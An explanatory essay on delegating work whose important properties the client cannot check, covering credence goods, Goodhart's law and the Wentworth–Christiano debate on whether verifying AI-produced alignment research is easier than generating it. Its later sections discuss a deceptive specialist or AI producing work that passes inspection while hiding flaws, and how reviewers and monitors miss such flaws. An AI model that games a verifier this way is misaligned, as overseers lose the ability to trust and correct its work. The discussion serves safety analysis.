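# Checkable and important properties: when delegated work passes inspection but fails at what matters

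## What the client can check and what the client needs

People depend on work they could not have done themselves, such as a surgeon's operation, a mechanic's repair or the software a contractor writes for a company. The client has to judge this work, usually with less knowledge than the person who did it. Some faults are obvious immediately or after a short trial, some appear years later, and some are never discovered. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in markets for repairs and medical care. More recently, AI safety researchers have taken it up, and they disagree about whether people could safely delegate difficult research to AI systems and judge the results.

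In June 2024 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The essay explained his disagreement with another researcher, Paul Christiano, over how easy it is to judge other people's work. A critic objected in the comments that checking that a chair is comfortable is far easier than building one. The critic could also tell that a computer types, that a water bottle holds water and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, but had no idea how to make a bottle or a grinder.

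Another reader assumed Wentworth was worried about something remote, such as chemicals from the chair's manufacture getting into the food chain. Wentworth answered that he meant sore necks. Many times he had sat at a desk until his neck hurt, then worked out that the positions of the chair, desk and screen made him hold his head at an awkward angle. He had adjusted to the angle without noticing, and the pain came later. The critic replied that some ergonomics are easy to check (a backrest is good, sharp parts are bad), and so is the central property of a chair, that one can sit on it. Wentworth agreed that every product has some desirable properties that are easy to check, and that a buyer can usually get them by paying for them, but he objected that they "do not typically include all the properties which are important to us".

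They were talking about different properties of the same chair, and neither disputed the other's facts. A few definitions help keep such properties apart. The *client* is the person or organization that hands over the work and must judge the result. The *specialist* is the person, firm or AI system that makes what the client asked for. A *checkable* property is one that the client can test with much less effort or money than it takes to make the product. A *hidden* property is one that the client cannot test before relying on the product, or can test only with a prohibitive amount of effort or money. A property is *important* if its absence would make the client regret accepting the work, or would if the client found out. In the forum debate, *verification* means judging whether a piece of work is good, and *generation* means producing it.

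For an office chair the two distinctions give four cells:

| | Checkable | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Important** | It bears the buyer's weight, has a backrest and no sharp edges, and feels comfortable for the first few minutes | It keeps the neck at a good angle through a working day at this desk and screen; it does the back no harm over ten years |
| **Not important** | The shade of the fabric, for a buyer who does not care about colour | Which shift at the factory assembled it |

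The critic's examples sit in the top left cell and Wentworth's in the top right. The borders between cells are less sharp than the table suggests. Many tests are neither easy nor prohibitively hard, and a client could run them given enough reason. A firm about to buy five hundred chairs can have ten employees sit in samples for a month, which no household would do. What a client can check also depends on what the client knows. Most patients can't tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a review of the economics of expert services, that a patient with a medical education may be able to.

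### Why a property stays hidden

Sometimes a test exists but takes too much work to use. Wentworth describes a contractor who delivers a large piece of code for an app. The client wants to know whether the code works as intended and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools, which prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification, could in principle answer both questions. But he argues that in practice writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that a good security engineer would still be suspicious of the tool's assumptions.

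Other failures happen too late or too rarely for a trial to catch them. A commenter on Wentworth's essay mentioned a chair that is bad for posture, where the back starts to ache years after the purchase. An engineer in the same thread listed zeppelins, supersonic transport and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people built and marketed them, and whose problems sometimes took decades to emerge. A fault that occurs only once in a thousand uses will fail to appear in a hundred trial uses about nine times in ten.

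A failure may be obvious while its cause remains unknown. Wentworth imagines a company in which a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once and works only if every part is right. The product fails, and the worker who made one of the connectors cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether that connector was sound, because isolating the faulty parts would be a large project of its own. To use invented numbers, suppose each worker independently gets the part right 99 times in 100. The product then works only about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). When it fails, the chance that any particular worker's part was bad rises from 1% to only about 1.6%, so a manager who saw only the failed launch would have almost no grounds for blaming or clearing anyone.

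Some clients do not know what to look for, or cannot say what they want. One commenter described a customer who gives a programmer vague criteria for an app. The programmer explains how the finished app works, and after much discussion the customer concludes that it is the wrong app, but may still be unable to describe the right one. Wentworth makes a similar point about choosing a refrigerator. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator best served his long-term values, he writes, he could not verify it. He does not understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

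The remedy depends on the obstacle. A larger budget will pay for an expensive test, and a longer trial will expose a slow failure, provided the failure does no lasting harm in the meantime. Neither helps much if the client doesn't know which test to order. Wentworth's sore neck combined two obstacles, since the pain came late and he was paying no attention to the angle that caused it. A commenter on the essay made a related point about software review, that the risky code is code the reviewer feels sure about but has misjudged. Code that the reviewer finds hard to follow carries little risk, because the reviewer can reject it or ask for an explanation. The commenter thought good reviewers rarely misjudge code this way, but often enough that bugs still slip through.

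### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify a product's qualities by when the buyer can learn about them. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) restates a distinction he introduced in 1970 between *search qualities* and *experience qualities*. A buyer can determine search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before the purchase, but learns experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. Nelson argues that the buyer's main power over experience qualities is the decision whether to buy the brand again.

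Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example. A later paper, *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, explains why the buyer can learn so little from the outcome. New brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, and a patient can be perfectly well after losing a healthy appendix. Bad outcomes are no better as evidence, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

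According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, this happens because buyers do not know which quality they need. They distinguish three ways a sale can go wrong. In *undertreatment*, the customer needs a complex intervention but gets a simple one that does not solve the problem. In *overtreatment*, the customer needs a simple repair but gets an elaborate one, such as a new engine when the old one needed an adjustment. In *overcharging*, the customer needs and gets the simple repair but pays for the elaborate one. Undertreatment leaves a symptom, because the car still does not run. After overtreatment or overcharging, the car runs well, so the owner has reason to complain only about the bill.

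Most products mix all these kinds of quality, so it makes more sense to classify properties than products. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends this, applying search and experience to attributes instead of goods. The colour of a chair is a search attribute, and its comfort over an afternoon is an experience attribute. Its effect on the sitter's back over ten years is close to a credence attribute, since backs ache for many reasons. Search attributes are checkable in the sense defined above. Experience and credence attributes are both hidden when the client accepts the work, but the client can judge experience attributes later, through use. A buyer who dislikes the tuna switches brands and the maker loses a customer, whereas a driver with needless new brake shoes goes back to the same garage, unaware that the old ones didn't need replacing.

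Clients who cannot observe a property often use a *proxy*, something they can measure in its place. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a proxy tends to become a worse guide once people work to score well on it. For example, a buyer may sit in a showroom chair for two minutes to judge how it will feel after a day at a desk. A manufacturer competing on those two minutes may choose soft padding even if it leaves the buyer's back sore by evening.

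The specialist need not be dishonest for this to happen. The literature on credence goods dwells on fraud, as Darby and Karni's title suggests, but Wentworth explains his disappointing household goods without it. A defect that buyers do not notice does not affect what they buy, so the company has no incentive to spend money removing it. He guesses that the engineers often know they are making trade-offs that a fully informed customer would not make, and he attributes the poor products to dysfunctional organisations and economic selection. His evidence is thin, mainly that most of the software engineers he knows at large technology firms speak of their own products with contempt. But the incentive he describes does not depend on that evidence, and it would affect even a firm full of conscientious people. Some specialists will also be as ignorant as the client. The designer of Wentworth's chair,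 for example, could not have known where he would put his screen.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that clients cannot judge the work they pay for may mean that hidden defects exist, that they are common and harmful, or that they make delegation worse than the client's real alternatives. Each meaning needs different evidence, and much of the argument in the comments under Wentworth's essay comes from people switching between them.

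Few people dispute that hidden defects exist. One critic accused Wentworth of defending this safe claim while relying on a bolder one, that all or most important properties are hard to verify. Wentworth denied needing the bolder claim. He was concerned with an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and in that case a single property that is both hard to verify and necessary for survival would be enough to block the plan of leaving the safety work to AI. The existence of a hidden defect can therefore decide the matter when one failure is fatal, but it matters much less for a product like a chair.

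The thread mostly offers impressions of how common and costly hidden defects are. Wentworth believes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way worth the cost of fixing. He calls this testable but very costly to test. Another commenter found the opposite: learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features they hadn't known about.

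For expert services, Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The difference suggests that better-informed patients avoid some unnecessary operations, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in health. Both figures come from trades in which the seller tells the buyer what to buy, which a furniture shop has much less power to do.

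The claim that delegation leaves the client worse off needs a comparison, and Wentworth's critics had a stronger case on this point. One did not much care whether a refrigerator had non-obvious flaws unless creating a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another pointed out that anyone with enough resources could find improvements to almost anything, whereas a buyer has little time for each purchase and wants to end up better off.

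Suppose a chair costs $200, gives its owner $1,000 worth of use and does $300 worth of unnoticed harm to the owner's neck. The defect is serious, and a remedy that cost less than $300 would be worth having, but the owner is still $500 better off than with no chair. Building one at home would take weeks and would probably reproduce the fault, because a person who cannot recognise a bad sitting angle cannot design a chair that avoids it. Doing the work oneself is still sometimes safer. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people who write their own software can keep to methods they understand, while those who check a stranger's code must deal with whatever the stranger chose to do.

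## The view that the client's ignorance limits delegation

Wentworth blames failed delegation mainly on what the client does not know. Specialists can be dishonest or incompetent, but he expects an ignorant client to get poor work even from many of the good ones, because the client cannot tell them what is needed or recognise it when it arrives. He developed this view in several essays between 2020 and 2024. Put as an argument, it runs as follows:

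1. Buyers choose between products on the basis of what they notice.
2. So companies have no incentive to remove defects that buyers don't notice.
3. Buyers miss a great deal that affects them, because they do not know what to pay attention to.
4. Most goods are therefore bad in ways that the buyer overlooks but would gladly have paid to fix.
5. The same holds for expert advice, software and research, where clients often don't understand what they want.
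6. So the client's ignorance is usually the main limit on delegating mental work that the client could not have done.

Steps 1 and 2 assume little more than that companies respond to sales. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about how much buyers miss, which only evidence about actual products can settle. Step 5 extends those claims to research by analogy. One critic complained that Wentworth never explained in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* why work that is hard to judge must also be hard to delegate. Wentworth explains most of this in his earlier essays.

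### Why paying more may not help

Wentworth's *What Money Cannot Buy*, published in February 2020, argues that rich clients often can't solve the problem by hiring the best specialist, because they can't tell who that is. He quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who says that managers who want beautiful products but lack taste can't recognise a great designer from a portfolio, and that awards mostly follow fashion and connections. Graham calls this the design paradox. Wentworth writes that startups with no engineer among their founders usually produce bad software for the same reason, since nobody there can tell good engineers from mediocre ones.

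Wentworth's main example is smallpox. In 1774 an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, was worried about an outbreak. Dairy farmers believed that cowpox, a mild infection caught from cows, protected people against smallpox. Jesty had already had cowpox, but his wife and two children had not, so he scratched their arms and wiped pus from an infected cow into the scratches. They were slightly ill for a few days and never caught smallpox, even in later outbreaks. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in May of the same year. Wentworth argues that offering a large reward would not have saved the king, because he had no way to tell Jesty from the many faith healers and sellers of useless remedies. Taking lessons would not have been safe either, since people who sell useless remedies will also offer to teach others how to make them.

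A commenter replied that the king lacked a method, the randomised trial, which a patron with money could have paid for. In such a trial, researchers assign people by chance to different treatments and count how many in each group fall ill. Another commenter pointed out that judging a trial also takes skill, for example to spot researchers who ran many analyses and reported only the most flattering. The first reply still weakens Wentworth's example, because a patron who understood trials could have compared remedies for many diseases without understanding the diseases. Jesty himself had no theory of why cowpox worked. A client may therefore need much less knowledge than a specialist has, and knowledge of a different kind.

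### Seven perpendicular red lines

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth describes what happens after the client hires someone. He starts with "The Expert", a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. This is impossible on a flat sheet of paper, because a third line perpendicular to the first is parallel to the second. The expert spends a minute trying to explain that the job is impossible, and the client concludes, "So in principle, this is possible."

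At best, according to Wentworth, the expert works out what the client really needs, ignores the incoherent parts of the request and perhaps adds a harmless flourish to keep the client happy. He describes three ways it can go badly:

- **Concealment.** The expert delivers something that looks right to the client and hides the problems. Wentworth presumes that this pays well.
- **Mutual misunderstanding.** Both sides believe they have communicated, but neither has any idea what the other is thinking.
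- **A well-meant wrong guess.** The expert gives up on the incoherent request, does whatever seems most likely to be right, and gets the client's preferences wrong.

Only concealment requires dishonesty. Wentworth illustrates misunderstanding with an early language model like GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives. Someone asks the model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model's internal workings correctly reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. None of them notices that a prediction about typical text has no particular connection with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects that at least 30% of the people who want to hand alignment research to AI would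 notice this mistake, and that real mistakes would be subtler.

He also thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because it starts with a competent and honest expert. In his view, a client that confused is at least as likely to hire someone equally confused, or someone happy to ignore the problems. In each of his bad cases the client, like the driver with needless new brake shoes, tends not to realise that anything has gone wrong. This rules out the usual way of improving a product, which is to try it, see what fails and fix it.

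### The bottleneck

Wentworth often describes the client's ignorance as a *bottleneck*, meaning the input whose shortage limits the result. He explains the idea in another 2020 essay, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, with the example of a medieval book-maker who needs 12 sheepskins and 30 days of a scribe's work for each book. If he has thousands of hours of scribes' time but only 12 skins, he can make one book, and hiring more scribes won't help. If he then acquires tens of thousands of skins, scribes' time may become the bottleneck.

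Wentworth applies this to money and power. A US president can give orders, and some order would probably raise national income at little cost. A few people may know which one, but the president can't distinguish them from the millions who wrongly think they know. He believes that knowledge becomes the limit at a fairly modest income, in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Two years earlier, he had left a well-paid job as a data scientist to focus on gaining knowledge.

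A reader of the essay distinguished two claims in it. The weaker claim is that things money cannot buy, including knowledge, can become the bottleneck. The stronger claim is that above some level of wealth, knowledge is the most common bottleneck, or the only one. The essay's examples support the weaker claim well enough. Supporting the stronger claim would require a survey of what wealthy people want and why they fail to get it, but the essay has only a few cases and Wentworth's own experience.

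In the 2024 discussion he extended the idea from resources to the properties of a product. Clients can usually outsource the properties they can check, so he argued that when an important property is hard to check, achieving it becomes the main bottleneck to solving the whole problem. He offered this tentatively, as the one version of his critics' bolder reading that he might endorse, but admitted that his thinking sometimes depends on it.

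Suppose a product succeeds only if it has five independent properties. The client can check four of them and gets each with 99% probability. The fifth is hidden and has a 20% chance of being right. The product then succeeds about 19% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself four times, then by 0.2). Even if the client spent the whole budget on better inspection and perfected all four checkable properties, the success rate would rise only to 20%. Doubling the chance of getting the hidden property right would raise it to about 38%.

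The result depends on the product needing all five properties at once. The benefits of an office chair roughly add up, so a better backrest is worth having even if the screen is at the wrong height. Wentworth's corollary also assumes that checkable properties are easy to get. A commenter on the 2023 essay listed projects whose success anyone could see but that were very hard to carry out, such as landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home. The hard part there was the engineering, regardless of what the client could inspect. The corollary therefore fits best where competent specialists are plentiful and the product fails without the hidden property.

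### Learning the subject

If the client's ignorance limits delegation, the remedy is for the client to learn. Wentworth first considers an easier option, designing tools that make mistakes less likely. He retells a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by accident, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Better design can prevent many such errors, but the designer has to know which errors to expect. A client who hires a designer to make up for a lack of expertise still has the original problem of finding an expert.

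Wentworth concludes that the best solution is for the client to become an expert too, or at least to learn what questions to ask and what is possible. He expects that a client who understands somewhat more will usually catch somewhat more mistakes, and he mostly blames overconfidence when people know just enough to harm themselves. In 2020 he advised starting by reading a few opposing views and looking at the incentives of the people giving advice, then practising the skill, collecting data and seeing what works. One commenter on the 2023 essay suggested that people who can't yet check an AI system could at least check proposed methods for checking it. Wentworth compared this to the client in the sketch hiring someone to plan how to verify the lines. He replied that she should stop inventing plans at ever higher levels and draw some lines on paper.

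This advice is reasonable for a client with one large job but hard to follow for a household with several hundred possessions. One reader of *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* agreed with much of the essay but could find no way to act on it. The reader was willing to spend more on sports shoes to avoid ankle injuries but didn't know which shoes would help, and had stopped wearing the last two pairs within a couple of months.

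Another reader asked why ignorance should count against delegation specifically, since people too ignorant to recognise a good solution to the alignment problem would presumably fail to find one themselves. Wentworth had answered a similar point by agreeing that, at any given moment, people who lack the expertise to delegate the work also can't do it. But their expertise can grow, which lets them delegate more. His case for doing the research oneself is therefore partly that it teaches people enough to delegate it later.

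He allows that delegation can succeed. In the 2024 essay he gave a "significantly nonzero" probability to successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, though he did not expect that sort of thing to usually work. In the same paragraph he gave roughly zero probability to the idea that judging work is generally easy, a belief he attributes to Christiano.

### Does the argument prove too much?

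Many people first object that clients delegate mental work all the time. One commenter on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* said that Wentworth's argument "proves way too much", since most white-collar jobs consist of delegated work, and people can often be confident in a result they couldn't have produced.

Wentworth answered that most of the successes fit at least one of three exceptions. Sometimes the client could have done the work, as his own boss at a software startup could. Sometimes nobody needs the work to succeed, and the aim is only to look good to non-experts. And sometimes the client is buying something standardised that takes little original thought, such as a simple will or mortgage. When delegation succeeds outside these cases, he thinks the client's own checking contributes little. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some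 idea of what should and should not work. He said he was describing the default outcome, and he expected disappointing results to be more common than complete failures.

The commenter offered harder cases, saying that Tim Cook could not have designed an iPhone alone, nor could Boeing's chief executive have designed a modern airliner. Wentworth replied that the client only needs to be able to do each piece of the work, down to the level of standard parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically met this condition at Apple and that Cook does not. He thought this was a major reason Apple has produced nothing as important since Jobs. He supposed that nobody at Boeing met the condition, so he expected its planes to be "probably wildly suboptimal all over the place".

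This reply weakens the argument considerably. Wentworth presented no evidence about Boeing's planes and inferred their faults from the theory that the example was supposed to test. If a working airliner counts as a mild failure because a better one was possible, then hardly any success could count as evidence against his view. The argument is more fairly read as the weaker claim that clients who don't understand the work get something usable but well short of the best. That claim is compatible with the commenter's point that delegation is worthwhile almost everywhere.

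Wentworth's own example has the same difficulty. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to build a simple app for keeping track of customers, and it turned out slow and full of bugs. When another commenter observed that nobody needs to write code to notice that an app is slow, Wentworth agreed and said that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle couldn't recognise a competent developer beforehand, and he couldn't afford to pay for complete apps from several developers until he found a good one. So the app's most painful defects were visible to him, and the expertise he lacked was in choosing whom to hire. A richer client could have kept trying developers, at least to avoid the faults that show up in use.

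### How common are the defects?

Another critic said that the 2024 essay made a very strong claim with nowhere near enough evidence. Wentworth replied that he wrote the post to locate a disagreement, not to convince people of the claim. Elsewhere in the thread, he said that testing it would require detailed research on many unrelated products, and that his view makes weak predictions about many things, which are harder to check than a few sharp ones.

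Some of what looks like a defect to a person researching a product will result from giving buyers something else they wanted. One reader who had researched pens in depth thought the results supported Wentworth, but another replied that the best pen depends on what it is for. Someone who lends pens out and carries them loose in a bag wants them to be cheap and not to leak, while a calligrapher wants something else. A similar doubt applies to Graham's remark that American cars are ugly because their makers have bad taste. A commenter on the 2020 essay argued that fuel economy, crash safety, visibility and luggage space leave designers few shapes to choose from.

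The researcher's ability also matters. One commenter thought that Wentworth finds so much wrong with household goods because he is smarter than many of their designers, and that most people could research the same objects and see little to improve. Wentworth partly agreed about the average person but thought an average engineer would see the faults, at least within their own specialty.

The essay *You don't know how bad most things are*, by a violinist who is an amateur at piano tuning, gives the most detailed example in support of this view. The violinist heard nothing wrong with the piano at an orchestra rehearsal, but the soloist and the conductor agreed to pay a tuner's exorbitant Sunday rate to have it fixed before that evening's concert. Most piano keys strike three strings at once, and the tuner showed the violinist that some of these were very slightly out of tune with each other.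 He also softened the felt on some hammers, which had hardened and made their notes brighter than the ones beside them. Once the tuner had pointed out both problems, the violinist could hear the first but could hardly hear the second. He concluded that markets supply fine quality only while enough people can recognise it, and that when those people disappear, everyone gets slightly worse pianos without knowing.

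The case is much stronger evidence that people overlook defects than that the defects hurt them. The audience would probably not have noticed an untuned piano, and the violinist was unsure how much better it sounded after tuning. Wentworth's argument depends on problems like his sore neck, which make the buyer's life worse even if the buyer never finds the cause. Reviewing the essay later, the violinist was no longer sure that such details matter to most people, and wondered why mattresses and mobile phones seem to keep getting better and cheaper while other things decline. The violinist suggested testing this for pianos by recording several before and after tuning and asking listeners which version they preferred, without telling them which was which.

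## The view that checking is easier than making

Paul Christiano defended the view that checking is easier than making in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, doubted that people could check a powerful AI system's plans or research. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's position was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thought it did not fit practical experience of research and development, and that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

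When a reader asked for five or ten examples from different fields, the fullest reply came from a commenter who knew theoretical computer science best. The commenter wrote that even a mediocre researcher in that field can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can tell that general relativity fits the known observations with far less work than it took to invent the theory. Someone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can judge it much more easily than they could build one. The commenter thought the same was true of philosophy papers and forecasts, but admitted that the evidence there was less objective.

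These examples assume favourable conditions. To judge a piece of software, the commenter wanted to use it, hear the programmer clearly explain what they did and why, and have them write good tests. A machine-learning paper usually contains too little data to judge on its own, so readers need the code or an independent replication. Most of the judges also have years of training, unlike clients such as Wentworth's uncle, who hired a developer for his septic business. Wentworth replied that checking isn't much easier than making in any field where most of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask. Someone objected that a person who can't hack can still see whether a particular hack works. Wentworth answered that a good hacker also cares whether other people can understand the code and modify it later.

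Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a narrower example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people would struggle to reliably evaluate a code base written entirely by a language model, because it might contain many subtle bugs and people are not good at finding them all. But if a second model flagged a possible bug, a person could decide whether it was real much more easily than they could have found it. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation, but his example compares confirming a fault with finding one, and both are parts of checking. The example still matters to clients, because people who would have missed a fault can often use a warning about it.

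### A comparison of costs

One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* stated the claim more carefully, suggesting that for many tasks, there is a way to delegate in which evaluation takes less effort than doing the work oneself, for a result of the same quality. Delegation can therefore be worthwhile even when checking is laborious.

Suppose a company needs a program that matches payments to invoices. Its own programmer would take 200 hours to write it. A contractor charges a fee worth 60 hours of the programmer's time, and the programmer spends 50 hours reviewing and testing the result. Delegation takes the equivalent of 110 hours and saves 90, even though the review takes more than a week of full-time work. If some deliveries fail the review and the company has to start again with another contractor, the expected total is 110 hours divided by the share of deliveries that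 pass. This is less than 200 hours as long as more than 55% pass.

Some faults will get past the review, but the programmer's own code would have contained faults too. Let *L* be the cost of a serious fault in hours, *d* the chance that one remains in the contractor's program after the review, and *m* the chance that one remains in the programmer's own. Delegation pays when

110 + *dL* < 200 + *mL*,

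or in other words when (*d* − *m*)*L* is less than 90. If the fault would cost 500 hours to put right, the contractor's program can be up to 18 percentage points more likely to contain it before delegation stops paying. If it would cost 50,000 hours, the margin shrinks to 0.18 percentage points.

The answer also depends on the standard the company sets. Suppose it wants to be confident that nobody can use the program to steal money. The programmer could write such a program in 300 hours by sticking to familiar methods, but would need 350 hours to reach the same confidence about a stranger's code. The fee brings delegation to the equivalent of 410 hours, so the company should write the program itself. A client who compares the effort of a cursory check with the effort of making something excellent has not shown that delegation is worthwhile. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's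 law*, notes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to write, while checking that it works properly is quick. A visitor can quickly check the parts of the site they can see, but not whether it stores passwords safely.

The size of the delegated piece also matters. A programmer in the 2024 thread described being lost when a colleague walks over and starts writing the next step of a half-finished job. If the colleague writes the whole feature, the programmer can review it much faster than they could have built it. But they often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the full project plan, and may only find out after users have had it for a few months. The programmer would rather decide the direction of the company's products than judge someone else's decision about it.

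If making gets cheaper, checking takes up more of the total cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes in his newsletter, models the arrival of artificial general intelligence. It predicts that the cost of automating work will fall exponentially, while human biology limits how cheaply people can verify the work. If the contractor in the example charged nothing, delegation would be a better bargain than before, but the programmer would still spend 50 hours on each review. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the programmer could review at most 40 programs, however many the contractor could supply.

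### Sudoku, sand and programs that stop

The view also draws support from an unproved conjecture in computer science that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. *NP* is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Sudoku is a familiar example. As Wei says, solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, but checking a completed grid is trivial. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second.

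*P* is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Wentworth gives a 10–15% chance that the two classes are the same, but his main objection is to the lesson people draw from the conjecture. Because NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, the conjecture shows at most that checking is easier than making among problems where checking is easy. He considers this a much less impressive claim. He thinks everyday experience has a similar bias, because people tend to outsource jobs whose results they can check.

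He offered a counterexample in which checking is harder than making. A program *halts* if it eventually stops running. Anyone who can program can write one that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that a pile of sand would illustrate the point just as well. Someone who has to make a pile more than 6 inches tall can make one of 12 inches. If they instead deliver one of 6.0000001 inches, the client would need very precise instruments and a clear idea of what "tall" means to tell whether it passes. But the client can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a client who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The client can't tell whether the program will ever stop, but can say "try again".

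The client therefore just needs a test that accepts only clearly good work, even if it rejects good work that is hard to assess. This approach fails when no work is clearly good on delivery. With an office chair, for example, the buyer has to wait to find out whether it will be good for their back over the next ten years, whichever chair they receive.

Another commenter argued that, for a question with a definite yes or no answer, checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof offered and work out the answer from scratch. This argument doesn't apply to Wentworth's counterexample, where the maker and the checker have different tasks. The maker may pick any program that obviously halts, while the checker has to handle any program it is given.

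### When the specialist wants to deceive

Wentworth thought "try again" would fail against a specialist who was trying to fool the client. Such a specialist would try to produce work that seemed clearly acceptable but wasn't, so the client would have no reason to send it back. Wentworth also questioned one of Christiano's everyday examples, that reviewing papers is easier than writing them. He thought this was true only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he expected almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review.

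Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He thought delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of spotting each false invoice, independently of the others. A supplier who sends ten false invoices will get away with all of them only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Those odds would deter many suppliers from cheating, but they would give little protection to a client whom a single fraud could ruin.

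Christiano's critics had raised deception in the discussion of his 2022 essay too. The commenter who supplied the examples replied that a firm trying its hardest to make chips that people will *think* are useful for machine learning will typically end up making useful chips. Useless chips that pass for useful ones may be possible, but they seem much harder to make. This is plausible for chips, because buyers run programs on them, but much less plausible for the credence goods that Darby and Karni described. A garage can sell a customer real brake shoes that the car doesn't need, without having to make a convincing fake.

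Christiano agreed that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, since an attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness while the defender has to search everywhere. But like Leike, he thought that people could quite easily confirm a weakness once someone had found it. If they couldn't follow the explanation, the person who found it could demonstrate it by breaking into the system. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He said he had never seen an attack that stayed hard to recognise after it was pointed out, and asked for examples.

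Wentworth replied that he would not expect to notice such attacks even if they were common, so not having seen any was very weak evidence. He suggested that juries often fail to recognise a flaw in one lawyer's case when the other lawyer points it out. Another commenter doubted this, since juries may also misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees. People could take software where running an attack shows whether a flaw is real, and look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. This seems right and makes the disagreement testable, although an informal look at one contest is a small test.

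A reader then objected that confirming a reported bug doesn't establish that no others remain. The client can keep fixing bugs without ever having good grounds to believe that the software does what it should. Christiano had left the discussion and did not address this problem. The history of mathematics offers a mild example. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians could have confirmed the flaw in it if someone had pointed it out, but they generally accepted the proof for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

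### Choosing a refrigerator

In the 2024 thread Wentworth went further and claimed that most real-world problems are not in NP. His main example was again the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. To put this problem in the form the theory requires, he would have to write a formula that is true exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one. He had no idea how to do that, even if the formula could include a perfect simulation of him. What he says he wants and what he chooses both differ from his long-term values, so he could not use the simulation to identify the best refrigerator.

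A commenter objected that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. In complexity theory, a problem is a precise mathematical question. Some precise questions seem to be outside NP, such as how many ways there are to make a complicated logical formula true, and computer scientists believe that answers to these are hard to check. Still, you can count the ways slowly by trying every combination, whereas nobody can describe any method, fast or slow, for the refrigerator. If Wentworth could write down a quick way of scoring refrigerators, the problem would be easy to solve as well as to check, because a computer could score them all and pick the best.

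The commenter concluded that the theory has little bearing on such choices, which weakens the arguments on both sides. Christiano's supporters can't use the conjecture about P and NP to show that judging a refrigerator is easier than designing one, and the example of the program that must halt doesn't show that judging it is harder. Another commenter said that people have enough computing power to check such things but have no idea how to do it.

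In some of Wentworth's other examples, the question is clear but the evidence is missing. In one, he imagined reading a paper that claims a particular protein mediates inflammation during skull surgery. He could look for poorly faked data, or for signs that the researchers had tried many analyses until one worked, but he could not reliably tell from one paper whether the result was basically correct. Christiano's side says much the same about machine-learning papers and proposes replicating the results. Replication takes less work than the original discovery if most of the original effort went into deciding what to look for.

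### Replies to Wentworth's account of Christiano

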